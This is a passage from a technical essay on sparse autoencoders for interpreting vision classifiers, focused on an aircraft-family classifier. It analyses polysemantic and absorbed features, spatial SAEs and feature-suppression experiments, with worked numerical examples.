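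$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(u_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

A feature that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts adds 0.5.

Suppose that, of 100 patches, 40 show a wheel and an engine, 10 show only a wheel, 10 show only an engine and 40 show only sky. Each concept is either on or off and has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so every concept that the autoencoder leaves out or wrongly includes adds 1 to the error. The table compares five possible autoencoders.

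| Features in the dictionary | Most features allowed per patch | Average error | Average number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine; sky | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wheel; engine | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wheel; engine; sky | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Wheel; engine; sky | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| "Wheel and engine"; sky | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With an average of one active feature per patch, the mixed dictionary has half the error of the clean ones. In the four clean dictionaries, the last two columns sum to 1.4, the average number of concepts in a patch. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this holds for every monosemantic autoencoder under the same simplifications. A clean dictionary can therefore match the error of the mixed one only by using more active features.

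When the dictionary has room for only two features, "wheel and engine" is a better choice than a clean engine feature if patches with both parts outnumber patches with an engine and no wheel, as they do here, 40 to 10. The rule depends on how often the two parts occur together, not on their correlation, so two parts can end up in one feature just because both are very common. In Sharma's classifier, each late vector carries information from a wide area, and the wheels and engines of an airliner on the ground will often contribute to the same vector, so we should expect some features like number 2545, which mixes wheels and engine.

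These calculations assume that concepts are perpendicular and either on or off, which isn't true of real activations. The more general theorem doesn't require this, but it is weaker. It shows that, for a given limit on active features, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the smallest achievable error and may raise it. It doesn't give the size of any increase, and it applies to the best possible autoencoder, which ordinary training may not find.

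Ordinary training seems to leave room for improvement. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on whole-image vectors from three vision models, adding a penalty on activations that the TopK step was about to discard. For a vision transformer trained on labelled images, with 32 active features, the penalty raised the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.346 to 0.474, while the share of variance kept went from 77.6 to 78.0 percent. So coherence can improve without reducing the variance kept. The trade-off did appear without the penalty, when moving from 32 to 128 active features raised the variance kept to 83.9 percent and lowered the score to 0.155.

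### Too few active features, or too many

An autoencoder can mix concepts when it has too few active features as well as when it has too many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 perpendicular concepts, an average of 11 of which were present in each vector. An autoencoder with 11 active features recovered all 50. With 18, it learned many correct features but mixed others, and with only 5, every feature was a mixture.

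They also built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to 5 active features. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary that training had found, so a researcher who compared the two by sparsity and reconstruction alone would reject the correct one. In a smaller test with five concepts, they started from the correct features and allowed an average of 1.8 active features instead of the true 2, and training moved the features away from the correct ones.

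The mixtures follow the correlations between concepts, including negative ones. If propellers and jet engines seldom appear together, a propeller feature in an overly sparse autoencoder takes on a small negative amount of "jet engine". The patches that activate it most strongly might all still show propellers, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem, and a similarity score might not either. The MonoSemanticity score's rise with sparsity is therefore weak evidence that the features are correct.

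### Hedging and absorption

An autoencoder's dictionary can also have too few features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a feature then takes on part of a related concept that has no feature of its own. They call this hedging.

Suppose an autoencoder has a single feature. Of 100 patches, 30 show only a wheel and 10 show a wheel with a gear door, and doors never appear alone. If the feature points exactly along "wheel", it misses every door, and the average squared error is 0.10. If its direction is 0.96 parts wheel and 0.29 parts door, the error falls to 0.07, because partly recovering the doors outweighs reconstructing the wheels slightly less accurately. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the feature fires on the same 40 patches either way.

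Absorption happens when the dictionary has room for both concepts and one of them implies the other. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose spokes appear only on wheels, and the dictionary has one feature for wheels and one for spokes. On a spoked wheel, a clean autoencoder fires both features at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. If the spoke feature's direction points halfway between "spokes" and "wheel", that feature alone gives the same reconstruction at a strength of 1.41. Because this lowers the penalty, training favours a wheel feature that doesn't fire on spoked wheels.

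The wheel feature would still look perfect in its top patches, which would show only wheels, but it would fail to fire on some patches that contain wheels. The same failure can leave a hole in an activation map, in the middle of the object the feature is named after.

The absorption study reproduced this with four artificial concepts and also found it in a language model, where one feature fired on words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" carried some of the starts-with-S direction. When the researchers removed that component, suppressing the feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested.

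Hedging gets worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wide ones, so changing the dictionary's size reduces one problem but worsens the other. In language models, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features and found it at every width they tested. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by forcing their first few features to reconstruct the input without the others. But those first features form a very narrow dictionary, which increases hedging.

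Absorption could also explain feature 2545, which may be a feature for some detail of the 737 that has absorbed the general concept of landing gear. If so, the dictionary should contain another feature that fires on the landing gear of most airliners but not 737s. Searching for one would be easy, since it requires only the activations and the family labels. Neither study tested vision models, so they don't show how likely such a feature is.

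### Concepts that overlap before the autoencoder sees them

In most of these toy models the concepts have perpendicular directions. Under superposition the directions overlap, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an autoencoder may then be unable to recover the concepts at all.

In one of their examples, a model stores three concepts in two neurons. If the first neuron stores windows and the second stores wheels as positive values and engines as negative ones, a patch with windows at 0.5, wheels at 1.0 and an engine at 0.8 gives the vector (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder then outputs feature values of 0.5 for windows, 0.2 for wheels and 0 for engines. The windows feature is the strongest, even though wheels are the strongest concept in the patch.

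Better training can't correct this reading, because a patch with windows at 0.5, faint wheels at 0.2 and no engine gives the same vector. The information was lost before the autoencoder received it. This kind of loss matters a lot for describing what is in the picture, but less for explaining the model's decision, because later layers work from the same vector and can't recover the difference either.

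Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder fully recovers concepts when they are extremely sparse, so that almost every vector contains at most one. Otherwise, concepts can shrink, as the wheels did, or vanish, as the engine did. The proof uses a simplified autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share weights and which has no sparsity penalty, and some of the failures come from that design. In another of their examples, three concepts have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, although 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have rebuilt the vector exactly. Their remedy gives less weight in the loss to neurons that mix more concepts, which made the features more monosemantic in their experiments.

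A late-layer vector from a tightly cropped photograph of an aircraft probably contains several concepts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to Sharma's autoencoder. This doesn't tell us how badly the autoencoder fails. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide large artificial datasets that combine overlap, correlation and hierarchy. They treat these as a minimum test, because an autoencoder that fails on data built from clean directions is unlikely to work on a real model.

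### Training that ignores neighbouring patches

None of these accounts uses the positions of patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, published in October 2026, argues that standard training also ignores these positions, and that this contributes to fragmented features in vision models. In its examples, a feature leaves holes inside the object it should cover, and different features represent neighbouring patches of the same region.

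The autoencoder processes each patch vector separately. If the vectors of one photograph are randomly rearranged on the grid, each still activates the same features, and the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty don't change. The loss is therefore the same for a feature that covers a whole wing and for one that covers the same number of scattered patches. Position does matter in real models, however. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predict its vector better than an equal number of patches drawn at random from the same image.

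Shuffling shows that the loss does not favour connected regions, but it does not show that the loss breaks them up. Neighbouring vectors tend to be similar, and a standard encoder usually gives similar vectors similar features. Fragmentation probably occurs where several features reconstruct a patch almost equally well, because the autoencoder may then use one feature for that patch and another for the next with almost no increase in loss.

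The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the dictionary into a smooth part and a local part. It first estimates a patch's smooth activations from the neighbouring vectors alone. It then subtracts their reconstruction from the patch's vector, and a second encoder represents the remainder with the local part. On an aircraft's fuselage, the smooth part might capture painted metal and the local part a door handle.

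If s_i and r_i are the smooth and local activations at patch i, training adds this term to the loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{\{i,j\}}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2-\sum_{\{i,j\}}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

The sums over {i, j} run over pairs of neighbouring patches, μ sets the strength of the term, and κ is a constant large enough to keep the local part from going below zero. If a smooth feature fires at strength 1 on two patches in a row of four, the first sum is 1 when they are the first two patches and 3 when they are the first and third. The term therefore favours adjacent patches, whereas standard training would treat the two patterns as equal. For local features the preference is reversed, which suits small details that differ from their surroundings.

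### Tests on artificial images

The first tests used artificial 16 × 16 grids with 256 known concepts, some spread over smooth regions and others confined to small spots. According to the study, concept recovery improved in 288 of 300 settings. The 288 seems to be an average over four kinds of autoencoder, each with 300 comparisons (five training runs in each of 60 settings).

The results varied by type of autoencoder. With TopK and a close variant, the spatial version did better on concept recovery and polysemanticity in every comparison, but always reconstructed worse. With the plain ReLU design, which Sharma used, it did better on those two measures in 85 to 88 percent of comparisons and again always reconstructed worse. With JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each feature, it did better on them in 96 to 100 percent and also reconstructed better every time. The JumpReLU result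 fits badly with the idea that autoencoders with cleaner features must reconstruct less accurately, unless the standard JumpReLU autoencoders were performing far below their best.

The comparison favoured the spatial version, which received the smooth and local parts of the data already separated, while the standard autoencoder received only their sum. A version with the same separated data but no spatial term beat the standard TopK autoencoder in 98 to 99 percent of 159 settings. Adding a weak spatial term improved the F1 score, which measures whether features fire on the right patches, in 91 percent of settings. A strong term improved it in 79 percent, but in one group of settings it lowered the score a third of the time. So the spatial term helps if its strength is right, but much of the success in the 300 settings may come from a separation that nobody can supply for a real image.

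### Tests on DINOv2

With DINOv2, the spatial autoencoder had to estimate both parts itself. The study trained dictionaries of 3,072 features on the pixel-labelled images of ADE20K. For each labelled class, it found the feature that best detected the class and divided that feature's F1 score by the score of a linear probe trained on the labels. With TopK and 16 active features per patch, the normalised F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent.

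Region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9. This measure compares the features active in two patches of the same labelled region with those active in two patches from different regions that are the same distance apart. But the share of variance kept fell sharply, from 70.4 to 52.4 percent. The table gives the results for other numbers of active features.

| Active features per patch | Standard TopK: variance kept | Standard TopK: normalised F1 | Spatial TopK: variance kept | Spatial TopK: normalised F1 |
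|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

The spatial version is clearly better in every row, but much of its advantage disappears when we compare autoencoders that reconstruct about equally well. At 61.1 percent of variance explained, the F1 scores are 58.0 for the standard version and 61.0 for the spatial one. At about 70 percent, they are 57.5 and 57.3, and the spatial version needs 16 times as many active features. With the plain ReLU design at 66.1 percent, the standard version scores higher, 49.1 to 44.8. The spatial version also produced a range of cleaner features that the standard one didn't reach at any sparsity level tested.

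The lost variance is mostly in details that change from one patch to the next. According to the study, these details don't carry concepts, which is reasonable for examples such as grass, ceilings and staircases. In Sharma's 7 × 7 grid, though, a wheel or a strut may fill a single patch, and such small differences separate one aircraft family from another. A spatial autoencoder trained on the aircraft classifier might give tidy features for fuselage and sky but lose the evidence the classifier needs.

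The study also reports higher ratings for monosemanticity and for the quality of activation maps. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the features from a single training run without being told which autoencoder had produced them, and no people rated them. Standard measures often disagree, and Mencattini and colleagues give a specific reason for caution about ratings by language models. They examined pairs of language-model autoencoders in which one was both sparser and more accurate than the other. In 89 percent of these pairs, a score based on a language model's judgments also rated that autoencoder as more interpretable, the opposite of what we would expect from their trade-off. Either the score is misleading or trained autoencoders are too far from the theoretical optimum for the trade-off to show. The comparison with pixel labels is better evidence for the spatial method.

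### How sparse is the aircraft autoencoder?

Sharma trained the aircraft autoencoder with a penalty of 0.01, which sounds substantial until we look at what it multiplies. The loss takes the mean of the squared errors over 768 numbers and the mean of the activations over 8,192 features. Multiplying everything by 768 turns the error into a sum, as in the standard formula:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + 0.01\cdot\frac{768}{8192}\sum_{j=1}^{8192} z_j \;\approx\; \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + 0.0009\sum_{j=1}^{8192} z_j$$

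where z_j is the activation of feature j.

If a feature's direction has length 1, activating the feature lowers this loss whenever the unexplained part of the vector along that direction is larger than about 0.0005. Blurring the block around feature 6392's strongest patches lowered its activation by 2.3 on average, so its average activation there must have been at least 2.3. The penalty outweighs the reduction in error only when a feature's contribution would be several thousand times smaller than that.

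It may be even weaker, because Sharma mentions no limit on the length of the feature directions. Without a limit, the autoencoder can double a direction's length and halve its activation, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty.

Sharma's autoencoder kept 99.78 percent of the variance, which also points towards a dense code, in which hundreds of features are active at once. An autoencoder with 8,192 features can rebuild a vector of 768 numbers exactly without finding any concepts. It could use one feature for the positive values of each neuron and one for the negative values, a total of 1,536 features, with up to 768 active at a time. These features would be as polysemantic as the neurons. In the DINOv2 tests, as the number of active features rose from 8 to 256, the variance kept by plain ReLU autoencoders rose from 40.8 to 85.4 percent, but their normalised F1 fell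 from 51.5 to 27.8 percent.

None of this proves that the aircraft code is dense. The encoder's ReLU can switch features off even without the penalty. DINOv2 is a general model, whereas Sharma's classifier had learned to separate 70 aircraft families. The classifier's last stage feeds almost directly into the final scores. That stage's vectors may vary mainly along a few dozen directions, in which case a few active features could reconstruct them almost perfectly.

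The average number of active features per patch would decide between these possibilities, but Sharma doesn't report it. The code is public, so someone could repeat the training and count. If the average were several hundred, each feature would be one small term in a long sum, and we would expect mixed features. They would also tell us little about what a properly sparse autoencoder would find in the same classifier. If the average were ten or twenty, density could not be the explanation, and absorption, hedging or the classifier itself would be more likely causes.

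Counting active features can't establish whether their number is right for this classifier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking the average overlap between feature directions, which in their toy model was lowest when the number of active features matched the true number of concepts. Training several aircraft autoencoders with different penalties and comparing this overlap would take little compute, although features can also change between training runs for reasons unrelated to the number of active features.

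A linear probe would address the original question more directly. A researcher could mark the wheels and engines in a few hundred photographs and train a probe on the classifier's 768-number vectors to distinguish wheel patches from engine patches. If the probe succeeds where feature 2545 fails, the classifier keeps the two parts distinct and the autoencoder has merged them. If the probe also fails, the mixture is probably in the classifier. The DINOv2 results already include a comparison of this kind. The best standard TopK feature for a class averaged little more than half the probe's score, so much of the untidiness in that model arises when the autoencoder divides the vectors into features.

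## What happens when the feature itself is changed

A feature may mix two aircraft parts, extend past their edges and still carry evidence that the classifier uses. Blurring can't show whether the classifier uses the feature, so Sharma also suppressed the eight aircraft features inside the network. This test used the same top 50 patches for each feature and changed none of the predictions.

### Suppression and its baseline

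Sharma encoded the vectors of the last grid, set the chosen feature to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the classifier on the altered grid. In the local test, Sharma suppressed the feature only at the patch where it was strongest, and in the global test at all 49 patches.

An autoencoder alters a vector slightly even when no feature is changed, so the effect of suppressing a feature should be measured from the rebuilt vector. Suppose a patch has the vector (2.1, 0.66, 0.88), the toy autoencoder rebuilds it as (2, 0.6, 0.8), and a classifier multiplies the three numbers by 0.05, 1 and 0.5 and adds the results. The original vector scores 1.205, the rebuilt one 1.1, and the rebuilt one without its wheel feature 1.0. Suppressing the feature lowers the rebuilt vector's score by 0.1, which is the feature's own contribution. The drop from the original score is 0.205, but about half of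 that is reconstruction error. Sharma reports all drops relative to rebuilt activations.

Stevens and colleagues deal with the error differently. They record what the autoencoder failed to rebuild, edit the feature, and then add the missing part back:

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

In the toy case this gives (0.1, 0.66, 0.88), which scores 1.105, again 0.1 below the original. The two methods agree when only a weighted sum follows. If several more layers follow, adding the error back is safer because the model then runs on its true activations, apart from the edit. The choice makes little difference for Sharma's autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations almost completely.

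### The eight features again

Suppressing a feature at its strongest patch lowered the true family's logit by 0.007 on average, and the margin by the same amount. Suppressing it at all 49 patches lowered the logit by 0.098 and the margin by 0.113. The true family's probability changed by less than 0.001 on average in both tests.

The last two columns of the table are calculations from Sharma's figures. One divides the global drop by the local drop and gives a range because Sharma rounds to three decimals. The other compares the global drop with the drop from blurring the 3 × 3 block.

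| Feature | Logit drop, one patch | Logit drop, all patches | Margin drop, all patches | Global drop ÷ local drop | Global drop as share of block blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1420, flap track fairings | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 8–25 | 0.2% |
| 1589, old cockpits | 0.005 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 15–18 | 1.7% |
| 2545, 737 landing gear | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 11–13 | 1.7% |
| 2817, Dash 8 gear struts | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 18–20 | 2.7% |
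| 3807, business jet windows | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 11–15 | 0.9% |
| 3822, biplane struts | 0.006 | 0.121 | 0.186 | 19–22 | 4.5% |
| 3892, 747 wings and engines | 0.010 | 0.237 | 0.352 | 23–25 | 5.1% |
| 6392, airliner windows | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 5–6 | 1.9% |

As in the blurring tests, the margins are more informative than the number of changed predictions. A drop of 0.113 can change a prediction only if the true family's probability against a single rival was 53 percent or lower, and an accurate classifier's probabilities are seldom that close.

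Suppressing feature 3892 lowered the score for the Boeing 747 by 0.237 and the margin by 0.352, so the strongest rival's score must have risen by about 0.115. This feature helps separate the 747 from its rivals, though only a little. Suppressing feature 6392 lowered the true family's score by 0.074, but the rival's fell by almost as much. We would expect this from a feature for airliner windows, which most airliners share. With feature 1420, the two scores fell equally, so the margin didn't change.

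### What average pooling does to one feature

The effect of suppression is easy to derive because the classifier averages its 49 vectors before scoring them. The one complication is that PyTorch's version of ConvNeXt has a normalisation layer between the averaging and the scoring, and Sharma doesn't say which version was used.

Let z_p be the feature's activation at patch p and d its direction. Suppression removes z_p d from the vector at each patch, and pooling divides the total by 49. The logit for family c therefore falls by about

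$$\Delta f_c \approx \frac{1}{49}\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{49} z_p\Big)\,(v_c \cdot d)$$

where v_c stands for the class weights after an adjustment for the normalisation. The product v_c · d measures how well the feature's direction fits the evidence for that family.

Suppose a feature fires at strength 2 on one patch and at strength 1 on ten others, and the fit is 0.3. Suppressing it at its strongest patch lowers the logit by 2 × 0.3/49, or 0.012, while suppressing it everywhere lowers it by 12 × 0.3/49, or 0.073.

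The formula is approximate because the normalisation layer subtracts the average of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, and both depend on the photograph. The layer also cancels any change that only lengthens or shortens the whole vector. The approximation should be good for changes as small as these, but less reliable for a blurred block, which changes the pooled vector much more.

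Pooling, which divides each patch's contribution by 49, is only part of the explanation. If the classifier had used only the feature's strongest patch, suppressing the feature there would have caused a drop of about 49 × 0.007, or 0.34. But pooling also divides the contribution of everything else in that patch by 49, and blurring the patch caused a drop of 0.478, about 70 times the drop from suppressing the feature there. Some of the difference arises because a blur also changes the vectors of neighbouring patches. The rest must come from other features in the same patch, as we would expect if the code is dense.

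### Active far beyond the labelled part

The fit v_c · d appears in both the local and the global drop, so it cancels when we divide the global drop by the local one. This leaves the feature's total activation divided by its activation at the strongest patch, which averages about 14. No patch can be more active than the strongest one, so the typical feature must be active on at least 14 of the 49 patches. If the other active patches average half the peak strength, it is active on about 27.

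This calculation is most reliable for the three features whose top 50 patches all come from one family, because the class weights are then the same for all 50. Feature 2545, labelled the "rear landing gear" of the Boeing 737, is active on at least 11 patches, more than a fifth of the picture. Feature 2817, labelled the landing gear strut of the Dash 8, is active on at least 17, about a third of the picture, which is more than a strut can fill. Feature 3892 is active on at least 22. The labels came from the strongest patches, where these parts are visible, but much of the features' total activation lies elsewhere.

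Sharma doesn't draw this conclusion, and activation maps would test it better. Still, the evidence here of poor spatial isolation is stronger than the stray engines and fuselages among the top patches. It also suggests that the labels "737" and "Dash 8" are more accurate than part names.

### How much of the blur's effect runs through the feature

On average, removing a feature everywhere lowers the logit about 2 percent as much as blurring the block does. If the formula holds, at most this share of the blur's effect passes through the feature. A blur can't lower a feature's activation below zero, so it can't remove more of the feature's contribution than full suppression does. The other 98 percent of the effect must reach the logit some other way.

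The two tests also rank the features differently. Feature 1420 had the largest drop from blurring and the smallest from suppression, while feature 3822 had the smallest drop from blurring and the third largest from suppression. The rank correlation across all eight features is −0.07. Eight features are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results give no evidence that features with more relevant regions are more influential.

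A researcher could measure the share directly by blurring the block, restoring the feature's activations to their values in the sharp photograph, and seeing how much of the logit returns. For these features we should expect about 0.1 at most.

### A control that could hardly fail

Sharma compared each feature with a randomly chosen one. Suppressing the random features changed the average logit by 0.000 in both the local and the global tests. So the selected features have a larger effect than random ones, but even a very small effect would have been enough to show this.

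A random feature is often already inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing. If 50 of the 8,192 features are active at a patch, a random choice is inactive there 99.4 percent of the time, and if 800 are active, 90 percent of the time. According to *Module contrib.classification*, the documentation for Stevens and colleagues' bird experiments, many of the activations its users see will be zero because features fire so rarely. The near-zero result confirms that the procedure doesn't lower the logit by itself, but it doesn't show that the eight features matter more than others active in the same photographs.

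Averaging the signed changes also favours the selected features. An active random feature may raise the true family's logit in one photograph and lower it in another, so the changes can cancel out in the average. Comparing average absolute changes would be fairer.

A better control would pick a feature that is about as active as the target, over about as many patches. Another would keep the target's activations but subtract them along a random direction of the same length. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the class weights, so this control would still have some effect. If removing feature 2545 had no larger effect than these controls, its direction would have no special connection with the Boeing 737. The partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues would be a stricter control here too.

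### Many features, near-duplicates or only a marker

Sharma attributes the weak effect to the evidence for an aircraft family being distributed across features, each carrying one piece, so that losing any one matters little. Two other explanations fit the same averages. The dictionary may contain near-duplicates of a feature, with almost the same direction and active on the same patches, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Or the feature may only mark where the evidence is, with a direction that barely aligns with the class weights.

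Near-duplicates can't become more active to compensate in this experiment, because the encoder has already computed every activation when the feature is suppressed, and only pooling, normalisation and a weighted sum follow. Any duplicates would need to have been contributing to the prediction already. For duplicates alone to explain a 2 percent effect, a feature would need more than 40 equally strong copies, which seems a lot even for a dictionary with a weak sparsity penalty. A few duplicates alongside many unrelated features would be more plausible.

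Two tests would distinguish between the explanations. A researcher can use the formula above to calculate every active feature's contribution to the logit and check whether the chosen feature's contribution is unusually small. They can then suppress that feature together with all the features that point in nearly the same direction.

| Explanation | The feature's contribution compared with other active features | Logit drop when its near-duplicates go too |
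|---|---|---|
| Many different features share the evidence | Typical | Still small |
| Near-duplicates share the evidence | Typical | Large |
| The feature only marks a location | Much smaller | Still small |

Some features may only mark a location, while others also affect the prediction. When Sharma removes feature 3892, the score for the 747 falls and its rival's score rises, so this feature does more than mark a location. Feature 1420 is the best candidate for a marker, because its region mattered most but removing it did not change the margin on average. However, its top patches come from several families, and it could support some of them and count against others, in which case the average would be close to zero even though the classifier uses the feature. Measuring the change in margin separately for each family would settle this.

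### Larger effects in other models

Other researchers have changed single features in vision models and seen much larger effects. Stevens and colleagues changed a bird classifier's answer by suppressing a feature for blue feathers. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) made a classifier unable to recognise churches. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) added features to a blank image and had a language model describe what it contained. The experiments differ in almost everything the pooling formula depends on.

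| Study | Features changed | Where | How strongly | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | One at a time, eight in all | One patch, or all 49 | Set to zero | Random feature, often inactive |
| Stevens and colleagues | One at a time, four bird examples | Not stated for the birds; all patches in scene labelling | Not stated for the blue jay | No random feature |
| Flovik | Mainly one dominant feature per class | Final weights, which act on one vector for the whole image | Increased until accuracy on the class is near zero | Other classes and two other editing methods; no random feature |
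| Ferrando and colleagues | One at a time, 1,000 in the control test | All positions of a blank image | Set using 500 validation features | Random vectors of the same length; directions of other features |

### From blue jay to nutcracker

Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier for 200 bird species on the class token of the last layer, which reached 79.9 percent accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected patches on the wing and found a feature whose other top-activating images also showed blue feathers. When they suppressed the feature, the classifier predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

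*Module contrib.classification* reports that this edit lowered the blue jay's probability from 0.49 to 0.10 and raised the nutcracker's from 0.15 to 0.31. The blue jay's lead over the nutcracker was ln(0.49/0.15), or 1.2 logits, before the edit and −1.1 after it. This change of 2.3 logits is about 20 times the average margin drop in the aircraft study. But the initial lead was small, and the same change wouldn't have altered a prediction with a lead of 5 logits.

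The nutcracker was already the second choice, so any edit that lowered the blue jay's score enough would have moved it into first place. The changes in the other species' probabilities are better evidence that the feature concerns blue feathers. If only the blue jay's score had changed, all other probabilities would have grown by the same factor, 0.90/0.51, or 1.76. The Florida jay, which is also blue, would have risen from 0.07 to 0.12. Instead it dropped out of the top four, where the lowest probability was 0.10, and the great grey shrike entered in third place.

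Three more examples follow the same pattern. Removing a feature for yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Removing one for a black necklace changed Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, and removing one for red feathers changed purple finch to field sparrow. Random damage would be unlikely to produce four changes that all make sense. However, Stevens and colleagues found their features by manual exploration and don't report how often such an edit fails, so we can't infer from four good examples how a typical feature behaves.

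The model's structure probably explains part of the difference from the aircraft study. One transformer layer remains after the edit, and its class token uses attention to gather information from the patches. Attention can give most of its weight to the bird, whereas average pooling gives each patch a weight of 1/49.

The strength of the edit may explain another part of the effect. In the same code, *Module contrib.classification.plot_logits*, a program for plotting the effects of edits, uses magnitudes from −10 to 10 by default, so these tools can go beyond removing a feature and push its activation well below zero. If the pooling formula held for large changes, subtracting 20 times a feature's normal activation would lower the average aircraft margin by 2.3 as well. Subtracting enough of a random direction would also change predictions. Without knowing the strength used for the blue jay,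 we can't tell how much of the effect comes from removing the blue feather feature and how much, if any, comes from pushing its activation below zero.

Stevens and colleagues also tested a model that labels each part of a scene. When they suppressed a sand feature at every patch, the model relabelled the beach as earth or water but left the rest of the picture almost unchanged. They take this as evidence that the features are independent of one another. If they only set the feature to zero, though, nothing could change directly at patches where it was already inactive. The result would then show that the feature was well isolated, but not that its direction is independent of the others. In another scene, suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van, so "car" was too narrow a label.

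### Making churches disappear

Flovik trained autoencoders on two classifiers for Imagenette, a set of ten very different classes such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. The main classifier, a ResNet-18, also averages its patches, but Flovik placed the autoencoder after that step. Each activation therefore covers the whole image, and the averaging does not divide its effect by 49.

Flovik's method changes the classifier's final weights permanently. If c_j is the entry for neuron j in the feature's direction, the weight from that neuron to class i becomes

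$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

where α sets the strength. For a direction of (0.8, 0.6, 0) and α = 1, the edit multiplies the three neurons' weights by 0.2, 0.4 and 1. At α = 2, the first two neurons no longer count at all. The feature's activation isn't in the formula, so the edit weakens everything those neurons carry, including evidence from other features. It is a much blunter change than setting one activation to zero.

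For each class, Flovik chose the feature with the strongest average activation and increased α. For the church feature, accuracy on churches was stable at first, then fell sharply to almost zero, while accuracy on the other nine classes barely changed. Ten autoencoders trained from different random starts learned different features but gave nearly identical curves.

The small effect on other classes rules out general damage to the classifier. It doesn't show that the autoencoder found anything special, because Flovik did just as well without one by adapting ROME, a technique for editing facts in language models. This method rewrote the final weights using the activations from a single church photograph, and it also reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other classes. Disabling one of ten dissimilar classes in the final layer seems fairly easy. The chosen feature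 is also nearly the same as the class, so saying that the model relies on its church feature to recognise churches explains very little.

A feature for towers fires on churches and on old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that the model can also recognise churches from other evidence, such as steeples and stained glass. If so, how much a feature matters depends on what other evidence supports the class, which fits Sharma's idea of distributed evidence.

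Flovik also found two conditions that make features harder to suppress. With a weak sparsity penalty, several features became active for the same class. When the classifier was trained with large batches of 64 to 128 images, some classes kept part of their accuracy however strong the edit. The aircraft autoencoder had a weak penalty, so its small effects may reflect its training as much as the classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, features were less specific and strong edits did more harm to other classes. With seventy similar aircraft families, the aircraft task is probably closer to CIFAR-100 than to Imagenette.

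### Describing features on a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues used better controls than the other studies. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two models that answer questions about pictures, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They then gave the model a white image, added one feature's direction at every position in the encoder, and asked the model to describe the highlighted element.

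Each description was scored by whether the feature fired on pictures an image generator made from it. One measure is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. Over 1,000 features in Gemma 3, the real directions scored 0.69. Random directions of the same length scored 0.44, and directions taken from other features scored 0.45. The average activation on the generated pictures was 0.353 for real directions and 0.008 for both controls.

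The controls matter because the largest version of Gemma 3 described a bird in flight when given the white image with no feature added, so a plausible description is not evidence on its own. Using another feature's direction is an especially good control because it may produce an equally clear description of the wrong thing.

Steering can also correct labels based on top images. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features where the two kinds of label differed most in how well they matched the feature's region. When the labelling model was given top images with the active patches highlighted, it described an animal for 125 features that steering had linked to the background. For example, one label based on top images was a bird on a branch among blossoms, while the steering label was a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Across all features, however, steering alone gave less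 accurate labels than top images did, and combining the two worked best.

Like the LLaVA steering tests, these results don't show that a prediction depends on the feature, especially since a blank image contains no competing evidence. Feature 2545 might well produce the description "landing gear" in such a test, but removing it everywhere in Sharma's photographs would lower the Boeing 737 score by only 0.073.

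## Single features, groups of features and retrained autoencoders

Suppressing one aircraft feature barely changed the output of Sharma's classifier, probably because the evidence for each aircraft family is spread across many features. If so, a single feature may be too small a unit to explain a prediction, and testing features one at a time may miss their combined effects.

### Three overlapping features

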